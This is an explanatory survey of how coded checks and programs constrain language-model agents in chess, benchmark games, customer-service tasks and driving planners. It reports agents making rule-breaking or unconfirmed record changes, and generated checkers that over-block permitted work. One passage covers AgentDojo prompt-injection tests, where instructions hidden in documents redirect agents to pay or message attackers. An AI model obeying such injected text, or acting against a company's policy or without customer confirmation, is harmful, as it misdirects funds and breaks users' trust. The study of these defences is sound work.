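Language models are trained on many chess games, and they follow the rules best in familiar positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that the share of legal moves was, on average, 4.72 times as high in familiar positions as in those least like the training data. In the least familiar positions, every GPT model tested made illegal moves at least 70% of the time. The chess engine Lc0, which combines a neural network with ordinary code for the rules, made no illegal moves.

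A simple remedy is to put a list of the legal moves in the prompt. *ChessArena* (2025) tested this with several models. Without the list, 8.7% of the answers from Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking were illegal moves and another 16.9% were in a format the software could not read. With the list, these figures fell to 0.3% and 2.1%. For a small model trained on chess, illegal moves fell from 30.7% to 0.2%. Even with the list, a model can still choose an illegal move, which a mask would prevent. Unreadable answers are a separate problem. In one setting without the list, OpenAI's o3 chose an illegal move only 1.6% of the time, but the software could not read half of its answers. *LLM CHESS* (2025) also found that some models never finished a game because they failed to follow the instructions for submitting moves.

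By late 2026 the best models still made illegal moves in ordinary games, but rarely. The chessbenchllm leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal. The models receive the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. They get one retry after an illegal move and forfeit the game after a second. The last column below, calculated from the first-attempt rates, gives the chance of at least one illegal attempt in 40 moves if each attempt carries the same independent risk.

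| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt | Chance of an illegal attempt in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (default) | June 2025 | 48 | 92.8% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | April 2026 | 55 | 96.8% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 52% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 8% |

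The newest models have played only a few games, so their exact ranking means little. Real errors probably also cluster in unusual positions. Still, the models have clearly improved since 2025, including in quality of play. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes a similar jump between the 2.5 and 3 generations of Gemini on Kaggle's own chess leaderboard.

The leaderboard also includes a program that picks legal moves at random, with an assigned rating of 400. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an estimated rating of 345, with a margin of error that includes 400. In these games, the model's chess knowledge from training gave it no measurable advantage over a few lines of code that always made legal moves.

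A model that almost always makes legal moves isn't necessarily a strong player. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, made legal moves 99.6% of the time, about as often as GPT-6 Astra, but its rating is about 350 points lower.

### How a model writes its own checker

Programmers often write a harness that checks each move an agent makes and blocks illegal ones. Lou and colleagues point out that this takes new work for every game. In their method, the language model that will later play the game writes the harness.

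The model writes two Python functions. One reads the game board as text and proposes a legal move. The other takes the board and a move and returns true if the move is legal. For chess, the code has to convert the text into a grid, locate the king and work out whether an enemy piece is attacking it, and the published code has separate functions for these steps.

The first version of the code usually contains mistakes, so the software tests it in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping whenever the code crashes or makes an illegal move. It collects up to five failures with their error messages. A component called the critic combines these into a report, which the language model uses to rewrite the code. The model revises both functions if the checker approved an illegal move, but only the function that proposed the move if the checker correctly rejected it.

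The software keeps every version of the program, because always repairing the latest one could lead to a dead end, for example if that version represented the board layout incorrectly. The versions form a tree, in which each new version branches off from the one it was meant to improve. The software uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to revise next. It keeps a probability distribution for how promising each version is, draws a random value from each and selects the version with the highest value. Versions whose moves are mostly legal are chosen most often, but weaker ones with a different structure are still chosen occasionally.

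The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, and 19 of the 32 games later used for matches needed fewer than ten. Standard chess took 64 rounds, while two other versions of chess took 19 and 16, so luck seems to matter a good deal.

During play, the language model proposes a move and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the software prompts the model again, with a warning that the last move was illegal. This warning can help the model choose its next move. Without it, repeating the same prompt until a move passed would give the same probabilities as an action mask. In another version of the method, the code produces a set of legal moves and the language model then ranks them.

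### What the checkers achieved

Lou and colleagues tested the method on 145 text versions of games such as chess, checkers, blackjack and Sudoku. They removed any lists of available moves from the game text so the code could not copy them. The finished code made no illegal moves in any game during new test runs of 1,000 steps, with ten random starting points per game.

In these tests the code chose its own moves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the moves and the code only checked them, some illegal moves still got through in seven of 16 one-player games. The share of legal moves was lowest, at 96.6%, in the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order. The paper does not explain this. The language model may have reached positions that never came up in the code's own games, and the checker may have been wrong about them. The software may also have run out of retries.

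The test could also miss checkers that are too strict. A chess checker that always rejected castling could get a perfect score, because blocking a legal move never lets an illegal one through, but the player would lose a legal option. Unlike the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, a generated checker comes with no proof that it blocks actions only when necessary.

The checker made a large difference in two-player games. Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker played the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 times in each of 16 games, winning 56.3% of the matches to Pro's 38.2%. It won 64.8% against Flash without a checker. Pro also had no checker, so some of its losses may have come from illegal moves, and the result against Pro does not show that Flash had the better strategy.

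The one-player games show where the checker helped. Rewards range from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the rewards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and for a program that plays without a language model.

| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone | Legal moves, with checker | Reward, Flash alone | Reward, with checker | Reward, GPT-5.2 High | Reward, code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
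| Peg jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.183 | 0.597 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.637 | 0.686 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| 2048 | 96.6% | 99.9% | 0.215 | 0.308 | 0.745 | 0.912 |
| Bandit | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.398 | 0.208 | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Average of 16 games | 94.1% | 99.4% | 0.673 | 0.745 | 0.844 | 0.870 |

In peg jump, illegal moves were a major obstacle, and the reward more than doubled once the checker caught most of them. In the fifteen puzzle, the model made far fewer illegal moves with the checker but still couldn't solve the puzzle. In the bandit game, where the player looks for the best of several options with uncertain payoffs, Flash hardly ever made an illegal move with or without the checker, yet its reward fell by almost half with it. That drop may be noise, since each figure for Flash is an average of only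 20 games.

A legality checker helps a stronger model less. GPT-5.2 High made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 games, but 22% of its moves in peg jump were illegal.

### A policy written entirely in code

Lou and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs that choose every move in the one-player games. The search then has to look for good moves as well as legal ones. If r is the reward at the end of a game, the score of a program is

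H = 0 after an illegal move, and H = 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise

A program that follows the rules but earns no reward scores 0.5, so any program that never breaks a rule ranks above one that always does. The average score at the end of training was 0.939. If the programs made no illegal moves, that score corresponds to an average reward of about 0.88, close to the 0.870 they earned in the final test.

GPT-5.2 High averaged 0.844. It did better than the programs in five games, tied them in eight and did worse in three. The programs had a higher average because they scored much higher in peg jump, the fifteen puzzle and 2048. All three games reward careful, systematic play, which code can carry out while tracking the board accurately.

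The Minesweeper program, for example, first uses the visible numbers to deduce which squares must be safe. If no square is certain to be safe, it estimates the risk of each one and picks the lowest. For squares with no numbers next to them, the estimate is based on a total of ten mines, described in a code comment as "a common setup". On a board with a different number of mines, the program would still run, but some of its guesses would be worse.

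Running the two GPT-5.2 configurations cost about $640, while the finished programs cost almost nothing to run. Writing the programs took an average of 89.4 rounds of revision, but this only has to be done once per game. The researchers did not try writing programs for two-player games, where a good one would usually have to simulate the opponent's replies.

### Where the method applies

AutoHarness produces a separate program for each game, and nothing it learns about chess carries over to checkers. The researchers hope to build a library of reusable parts. They also left out nine games in which players communicate freely, such as *Mafia*, where players try to identify secret opponents through discussion. Almost any sentence is allowed in these games, so a legality check would have little to rule out.

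The method also needs an environment that reports errors quickly and reliably. A chess program rejects illegal moves at once, and they do no harm in training. The simulated airline in τ-bench gives no error message when an agent charges for the wrong number of bags, so the search would have no feedback to learn from. In a real bank, the search would have to break rules to discover them, and that could do harm.

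### Who writes the code and what it decides

The *Dota 2* team started with many scripted actions and handed them over to the network when it could handle them. The AutoHarness researchers went in the opposite direction, starting with a language model that made every decision and moving the legality check, and in some games every choice, into code.

| Agent | Who wrote the code | What the code decides | What the network decides during play |
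|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Programmers | Which main actions are available, what to buy, which spells to improve, where the courier goes | Movement, combat and the timing of purchases |
| Flash with a checker | The language model | Whether a proposed move is legal | Which move to propose |
| Code alone | The language model | Every move | Nothing |

The code in the last row is a rule-based system, even though a neural network wrote it. It can play without the network, and a programmer can read and test it like any other program.

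Mistakes are also easier to find in legality checkers than in item scripts. If a checker approves an illegal move, the error can show up within one move. A poor item list in *Dota 2* shows up only as a slightly lower chance of winning over many games, which made the item scripts hard to improve by hand. They would also be hard to generate with AutoHarness, unless the search could play enough full games to distinguish a good list from a slightly better one.

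## Language model agents for customer service and office work

AutoHarness relied on games that reject illegal moves, but a shop's order system may carry out a refund that breaks company policy, because the policy is a document written for employees. Companies that use language model agents usually put this document in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Some newer systems add code that checks each action against the policy before carrying it out. Others use a program to run the whole procedure and call a model only where the work needs judgment.

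Much of the evidence comes from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which simulated customers bring an agent 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks. Some tasks require the agent to change the company's records correctly, and others require it to refuse a request (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). In telecom, customers must also do some steps themselves, with tools the agent cannot use.

### A refund rule in a prompt and in code

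The retail policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Suppose a shop has the same rule, and a customer who bought a lamp with one credit card asks for a refund to another. If the rule appears only in the prompt, the model has to take it into account, look up the original payment and decline the request. It will usually do so, but when it doesn't, the shop sends the refund to the wrong card.

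With a check in code, the harness intercepts the model's request to issue the refund and tests a few conditions first.

| Condition | Where the code looks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has logged in | Record of a successful customer lookup | Yes |
| The order belongs to this customer | Order database | Yes |
| The money goes to the original payment method or a gift card | Payment record | No |
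| The customer has confirmed this refund | Record of confirmations | Yes |

One condition fails, so the code blocks the request and returns an error that identifies the broken rule. The model can then explain the problem to the customer or resubmit the refund with the original card.

Code that checks an agent's actions must not rely on the model for facts such as whether the customer has logged in. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so a model that wrongly treats the customer as logged in still cannot issue a refund. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also blocks a tool call whenever the information needed to judge it is missing. In both systems a confirmation works only once, so an agent cannot use one "yes" for two refunds.

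### Turning a written policy into checks

A programmer can write such rules in a small special-purpose language. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) designed one in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In their example, a money transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user for approval. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or make the model reconsider.

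Wang and colleagues tested the language on agents that run code, operate simulated household robots or drive cars, but not on company policies. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions.

Yu and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a language model turns a company's policy into rules. Their compiler prompts a model five times to propose rules, using only conditions from a list that people prepared in advance. Ordinary code then tests every proposed rule for defects, which it found in 29 of the 79 proposed for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer. After merging duplicates and dropping rules that did not win a majority vote, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules.

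The shop's login rule had one of these defects. The policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. But customers log in through two of the blocked tools, which look them up by email address or by name and zip code, so no customer could have logged in. The compiler compared the tools that the rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition, and unblocked the tools that were in both groups.

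In a separate trial without any of the tests, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake. The tests mostly check rules one at a time, so two rules can still each block the tool that would satisfy the other.

A rule can run without errors and still reverse the policy. Under the telecom policy, agents must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. In an early version, the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying recorded conversations in which the agent had worked without checks. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

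### Violations prevented

Yu and colleagues ran the finished rules with Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. They measured violations with separate, hand-written sets of 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules. The table counts only calls that change the company's records.

| | Airline, no checks | Airline, with checks | Retail, no checks | Retail, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed records | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
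| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks solved, single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks solved in all of four attempts | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

Most violations were changes the agent made without the customer's confirmation, and their number depends on how one reads the policy. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the violation rates without checks fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The checks still reduce these rates to 2.6% for the airline and 5.3% for the shop.

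The retail result is the clearer of the two. The agent made nearly as many changes as before, but far fewer broke a rule, and its success rate did not differ significantly.

On airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes, and its success rate rose. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones the agent should refuse, so an agent that never changed anything could solve up to 48% of the tasks. With the same checks, Llama 3.3's success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%, while the number of changes it made in 250 conversations fell from 413 to 28. Much of the airline gain probably came from tasks in which doing nothing was correct. Preventing changes in those tasks is useful, but the gain is weak evidence of how well the agent handles requests that the policy permits.

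Sankar and colleagues tested smaller models on all three τ²-bench domains, with 45 rules written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. They proved that their software allows a call only if it meets the formal definition of the rules. The proof does not cover whether the rules match the company's policy, so people had to check that by hand.

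Five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records across 1,390 conversations without checks, and none with the checks. Overall success fell from 72.7% to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop, when the software refused calls without explanation. When the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the difference from 72.7% could be due to chance.

When a refusal came with a hint, agents later met the missing requirement and completed only 9.1% of the blocked actions, compared with 5.5% after a refusal without one. Many of the other blocked actions would have broken the policy whatever the agent did.

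Software can sometimes find a permitted version of a blocked call itself. Sankar and colleagues took 252 calls that the checks had blocked because of a wrong value, and searched for a small edit to each that would satisfy the rules. They found one for 88 calls, and in 64 of those the edit changed a refund's destination to the original payment method, as in the lamp example. The search ran after the conversations had ended, so its effect on success is unknown.

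### Legitimate work blocked

The airline policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets the customer change cabins. Agents make both changes with the same tool, and the compiled rule blocked that tool for all basic economy tickets. In a sample of refused calls from successful conversations, Yu and colleagues found four refusals of permitted cabin changes. Their hand-written rules contained the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. The researchers discovered it only when another language model judged the refusals against the full policy.

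Strict rules interfere much more with an agent's ordinary work when that work involves acting on what it reads. Yu and colleagues also tested their checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or message that the agent will read. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote one for each of its four settings. The main rule was that the agent may send to, share with or pay only targets the user has named, except that in banking it may also pay people the user has paid before.

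| Setting | Successful attacks, no checks | Successful attacks, with checks | Ordinary tasks solved, no checks | Ordinary tasks solved, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office documents and email | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack workplace chat | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The rule, which depends on who named the target of an action, blocked payment of a banking bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. Many Slack tasks require the agent to find a name or web address in one message and use it elsewhere. Injection attacks work the same way, so the rule blocks both.

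The rule also missed some attacks. In 8 of 288 banking tests, the agent responded to an injected instruction by paying someone the user had paid before, which the policy allows. AgentDojo does not count these payments as successful attacks, because the money did not go to the attacker.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

A policy may allow an agent to make a booking only after the customer says "yes", but the agent's call to the booking tool is the same whether or not the customer has agreed. A check that receives only the call must therefore either block bookings the customer agreed to or allow bookings the customer did not agree to. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results.

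The study compared two ways to enforce the policy. ToolGuard, an earlier method by Naama Zwerdling and colleagues, generates Python checks that cannot read the conversation. In PolicyGuard, a second language model reads the entire conversation before each change, approves or blocks it, and tells the agent what is missing. The table gives the share of airline tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts.

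| Agent | Policy in the prompt only | With ToolGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard's generated checks blocked 71% to 79% of the changes that the agents attempted. Of the 26 tasks that required a change, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 13 every time without ToolGuard and 5 with it. The checks made the strongest agent worse because it had already been handling many of these tasks correctly.

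With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in every attempt. The improvement on the other 26 was at most two tasks, so PolicyGuard mainly made agents better at refusing. With only 50 tasks, a 12-point gain is six tasks, and the evidence is convincing only when the three agents' results are combined.

PolicyGuard's model can also make mistakes, and checking each attempted change requires an extra model call. Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and found that conversations took 74% longer than with coded checks, which needed about three microseconds per decision. The two methods did not differ significantly in task success. A smaller local model doing the checking did significantly worse than the code.

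Designers can make some of these rules easier for code to check by changing how customers respond. If the customer confirms a refund by pressing a button that shows the amount and the card, the software has a definite record and does not have to interpret the conversation. Sankar and colleagues designed their checks for a screen like this, but in their experiments a language model simulated the screen and sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly.

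Other rules need judgment no matter how the designer builds the interface. *PROBE* (2026) lists 20 policies for a flight-booking agent, and code can check 16 of them. The remaining four concern whether the agent mentioned premium options, suggested a round trip, obtained explicit confirmation and kept internal pricing private. A confirmation button would let code check that the user had confirmed, but not whether the agent had suggested a round trip.

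### What the checks leave out

Code can enforce only the rules written into it. In the retail test, Yu and colleagues found 40 violations that got past the checks. Of these, 21 were refunds to the wrong card or exchanges of an item for the same item. The compiler had produced no rule for either case, so the check in the lamp example was missing from the finished system. The compiler had drawn rules from only eight of the twelve sections of the retail policy.

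Checks on tool calls also don't cover what the agent tells the customer. Sankar and colleagues tested attacks meant to make an agent write something harmful in its reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with the checks and 41.0% without them.

### Programs that call a model

A policy check can block a wrong step, but the model still has to choose the right one. In *LLM-as-Code*, the June 2026 paper comparing sampled steps with loops in code, Qi, Zhang and colleagues propose that a program choose the order of steps and call the model for individual pieces of work.

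One example is the task of writing a report on eight web pages. If a language model chooses each step, it may fetch one page twice, skip another or write the report too early. A three-line loop can instead fetch each page once and call the model to summarize it. This prevents the model from skipping a page, though it can still write a bad summary.

The program also limits the length of the model's input. An ordinary agent receives a growing transcript of everything it has done. In the design of Qi, Zhang and colleagues, each model call receives only the steps that led directly to it, plus short summaries of finished work. A call that summarizes the eighth page does not include the full text of the previous seven. The length of the input therefore depends on how deeply the program's functions are nested, not on how many steps have run.

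Qi, Zhang and colleagues applied the design to OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a limit of 15 steps, their agent completed 86.8% of the tasks. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. The two complete systems use different software, so the loop in code may account for only part of the difference.

The customer support flow charts that a Hybrid Code Network outperformed also fixed the order of steps, but they failed when customers phrased answers in unexpected ways. A program that calls a language model can have the model interpret those answers. *STAGE* (2026) does this for company policies. Its code follows a chart of the procedure, gives the model one limited task at a time and checks each result before moving on. Salesforce and Rasa sell similar products. Salesforce says its customers can script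 some of an agent's steps and leave others to a model. Rasa says it uses a model to interpret messages and prepared flows to carry out the business process.

### How ABCAgent writes and reuses a program

*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes ABCAgent, in which a language model writes a Python program for a task. The model revises the program if it crashes or if a second model finds a problem. The software then stores the program for similar tasks.

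The values that may change from task to task appear as named parameters at the top of the program. One of the stored programs solves a school math problem about fish called remoras attached to a whale, which asks for their combined length as a percentage of the whale's. With 8 remoras of 3 inches each and a whale of 10 feet, the calculation is

8 × 3 / 12 / 10 × 100 = 20%

In another version of the problem, the remoras are 30 inches long and the whale is 80 feet long. A short model call extracts the new numbers, and the same program calculates the answer, 25%, without repeating the original reasoning.

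The program's variables also serve as the agent's memory. Once the program has stored the whale's length as the number 10, a later step can use that exact value, whereas a model would have to find it again in a transcript. In a loop over customer records, the programming language tracks which record comes next. The program can still call a model for steps that are hard to write as code. About 7% of the programs for general research questions did this, and none of the programs for the math problems did.

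A program could declare a parameter and then ignore it, for example by always using the number from the first task. Before storing the program, ABCAgent therefore has the model propose variants of the task, such as one with a different number of remoras. If the program's behavior does not change as it should, the software rejects the program.

Qi, Lyu and colleagues tested this check on office tasks that required entering 30 records. Without it, the programs entered none of the records correctly, and one entered the same values every time. With it, they entered 63.9% correctly, compared with 53.3% for an agent without a stored program. The check made almost no difference in versions of ABCAgent where stored code did not run the loop.

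If a stored program can't solve a new task with new values alone, the model revises it, and the revised program must still solve the tasks it solved before. Hybrid Code Networks had a similar safeguard, since developers retrained the network whenever it stopped reproducing its example dialogs. On math problems, stored programs solved 96% of the earlier problems of the same type, while programs written separately for single problems solved 83%.

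### Results against a neural agent

Qi, Lyu and colleagues compared ABCAgent with a neural agent, in which the model chooses every step. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the τ²-bench tasks, the table shows the share each agent solved in all four attempts. The last column is the neural agent's cost divided by ABCAgent's, so ABCAgent was cheaper where the number is above 1.

| Tasks | Neural agent | ABCAgent | Cost ratio |
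|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom service (τ²-bench) | 47.4% | 71.9% | 12.9 |
| Airline service (τ²-bench) | 58.0% | 60.0% | 5.7 |
| School math with changing numbers | 97.3% | 98.3% | 7.0 |
| General research questions (GAIA) | 76.4% | 72.7% | 0.9 |
| Variations on GAIA questions | 59.5% | 57.1% | 1.2 |
| Office tasks with loops and conditions | 58.3% | 64.3% | 1.0 |
| One-off office tasks on the web | 84.9% | 62.4% | 0.4 |

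Only the telecom and math differences meet the researchers' standard for statistical significance (p below 0.01). The large gap on one-off web tasks does not meet it (p = 0.041). The airline difference is one task out of 50.

The telecom comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of writing the procedure as a program, because ABCAgent wrote its program after reading transcripts of earlier runs, which the neural agent did not have. In another experiment, the researchers also gave the transcripts to a neural agent. Its success rate in single attempts rose from 60.3% to 67.1%, while ABCAgent reached 78.9%. The transcripts alone accounted for just over a third of ABCAgent's lead over the neural agent without transcripts. The program seems to account for much of the rest, although the two agents also ran on different software.

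Differences between test setups can affect scores as much as the differences between agents that a study is meant to measure. The standard τ²-bench agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 58% of airline tasks in all four attempts here, compared with 72% in the study by Kang and colleagues. The reason is unclear, but it may be that different models played the customers. Whatever the reason, ABCAgent's 60% and PolicyGuard's 78% do not show which is better.

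### Solving a task four times in a row

ABCAgent solved telecom tasks in 81.6% of single attempts. With equally difficult tasks and independent failures, its chance of four successes in a row would be

0.816⁴ ≈ 0.44

The actual figure was 71.9%, so ABCAgent's failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-4o's were on τ-bench. The two percentages imply that ABCAgent solved 82 of the 114 tasks every time and succeeded in only about a third of its attempts at the other 32.

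The neural agent's failures were also concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded in 60.8% of single attempts, solving 54 tasks every time and succeeding in about a quarter of its attempts at the other 60. ABCAgent therefore did better mainly because it solved many more tasks every time. Averaged over four attempts, it did better than the neural agent on 46 of the 114 tasks and worse on 16.

A program that always fails on one kind of request can be easier for a company to manage than one that fails at random, because the company can find that kind of request in testing and send it to a person.

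### Where reuse pays

Writing a program costs extra at first. If writing it costs A, each run costs c, and the neural agent costs C per run, the program starts to save money after

A / (C − c)

runs. On telecom, ABCAgent recovered its writing cost after about 1.4 passes through all the tasks, and on airline after about 2.4. The cost ratios in the table leave out this initial cost. Including it, the saving over four passes works out at roughly 2.4-fold for telecom and 1.5-fold for airline, well below the 12.9 and 5.7 for running a finished program.

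Math problems with changing numbers are well suited to program reuse, and ABCAgent solved 92.6% of them without writing a new program. On a subset of 1,000 problems, the neural agent cost about 14 cents per problem. ABCAgent cost about the same when it wrote a new program each time, but only about 1 cent per problem when it reused programs.

The variations on GAIA questions were less regular, and ABCAgent could solve only 20.1% of them with an existing program. For example, a question about a new Boggle board needs a new search for words, so changing a few numbers in the old program does not help.

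ABCAgent could not reuse programs on the one-off web tasks. It paid for a new program for each task, so it cost about 2.4 times as much as the neural agent. It also succeeded less often, for a different reason. In 22 of 35 failures, the program left the browser on the wrong page, and in 14 of those it never completed the checkout for an order. Qi, Lyu and colleagues suspect that the programs did not check which page they had ended on. A neural agent looks at the page after each step and can notice that something is missing.

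### Errors that a program repeats

A stored program makes the same mistake each time the same conditions arise. When ABCAgent entered records in a loop, most of its errors were in fields it got wrong on at least 80% of the records that used them. Longer loops copied an existing mistake into more records but did not make a new one more likely.

The variant check catches a program that ignores its parameters, but it can miss a parameter with the wrong value. In one Boggle task, the user wanted the second-longest word, but the program's rank parameter was set to 1, so it returned the longest. The comments at the top of the program described the task correctly, so a reader could have seen the contradiction without running the code.

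Qi, Lyu and colleagues recommend that people review stored programs before using them for consequential actions. In the lamp example, sending a refund to the wrong card in one conversation costs the shop one refund. A refund program with the wrong rule would send every such refund to the wrong card until somebody noticed, and then one correction to the program would fix all later refunds.

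## Learned and hand-written planners in driving tests

The planner is the part of a driving system that decides the vehicle's path and speed. Like a customer service agent, it has to follow explicit rules while dealing with people who do unexpected things. Since 2023, researchers have tested rule-based, learned and hybrid planners on the same simulated trips. Rule-based planners easily won the early comparisons. By late 2026, the best learned planner and the best hybrid scored almost the same on the most widely used test, and the ranking of several others depended on how the simulated traffic behaved.

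### Two ways to test a planner

Most of these comparisons use nuPlan, which combines 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a simulator that starts from recorded scenes. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Towards learning-based planning*. The planner receives a detailed map and the positions of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and objects, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

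An open-loop test replays a recorded drive, and the planner predicts where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. The score measures how close the prediction is to what the human driver did, and the prediction never moves the vehicle. Task 6 of the restaurant benchmark was an open-loop test.

In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions determine what happens next. If it lets the car drift toward the curb, its next decision starts from there. Each closed-loop test in nuPlan lasts 15 seconds. In the non-reactive version, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, even if they hit the test vehicle. In the reactive version, a simple program controls the other vehicles so they can brake for the test vehicle, while pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

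The closed-loop score for one scene, from 0 to 100, is

score = 100 × M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

T measures whether the vehicle keeps a safe time to collision, P its progress compared with the human driver's, S whether it respects the speed limit, and C comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. M is the product of penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and failing to move forward. A vehicle that makes 80% of the human driver's progress but is otherwise perfect scores 93.75. If it also causes a crash with another car, M is zero, so the score is zero. A few serious failures therefore lower a planner's average more than many slightly uncomfortable rides.

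### The Intelligent Driver Model

The program behind nuPlan's reactive traffic is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v and the distance s to the vehicle ahead:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here a is the highest acceleration, v₀ the target speed, and s\* the gap the vehicle should keep. In the full model, s\* grows with speed and with how fast the vehicle is closing in on the one ahead. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration decreases near the target speed.

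For example, a car might be driving at 10 meters per second with a target speed of 15, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², an exponent of 4 and a desired gap of 10 meters. On an empty road it accelerates at 0.80 m/s². With another car 20 meters ahead, it accelerates at 0.55 m/s². When the gap is 10 meters it decelerates at 0.20 m/s², and at 5 meters it decelerates at 3.2 m/s².

The formula controls only speed. nuPlan's programmers turned it into a planner by adding a search for a route through the map. The vehicle follows the center line of the chosen lanes, so it cannot overtake or steer around anything.

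### The 2023 comparison

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested this planner against several learned ones on Val14, a selection of 1,118 scenes of 14 types. Most earlier studies of learned planners had compared them only with one another.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, non-reactive | Closed-loop, reactive |
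|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and network | 84 | 93 | 92 |

The learned planners drove badly, although they predicted human driving well and the 23-year-old formula predicted it poorly. The formula's driving score of 77 was higher than any of theirs.

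PDM-Open, a small network built by Dauner and colleagues, shows how large this mismatch can be. It receives only the lane's center line and the vehicle's own recent motion, with no information about other road users, yet it had the best open-loop score. In a closed-loop test, each small error changed the starting point of the next prediction, and in one published example the vehicle eventually left the road. In the same scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which did no harm but gave it a very poor open-loop score.

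Improving one score could lower the other. When the researchers cut IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth, its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, but its reactive score fell from 77 to 54.

### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

PDM stands for Predictive Driver Model. PDM-Closed improves on IDM by trying out several plans before it drives. It first finds a route and extracts the center line. It then forecasts the movements of nearby road users, assuming they keep their current speed and direction.

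Next, PDM-Closed produces 15 proposals by running the IDM formula with five target speeds and combining each with three positions in the lane, on the center line and one meter to either side. It uses several speeds because Dauner and colleagues had found that a single target speed made IDM too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others. The speeds range from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, so on a street with a limit of 50 km/h, they would be 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h.

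The planner simulates four seconds of each proposal, including how the vehicle's controller would deviate from the planned path. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. If even the best proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner triggers emergency braking.

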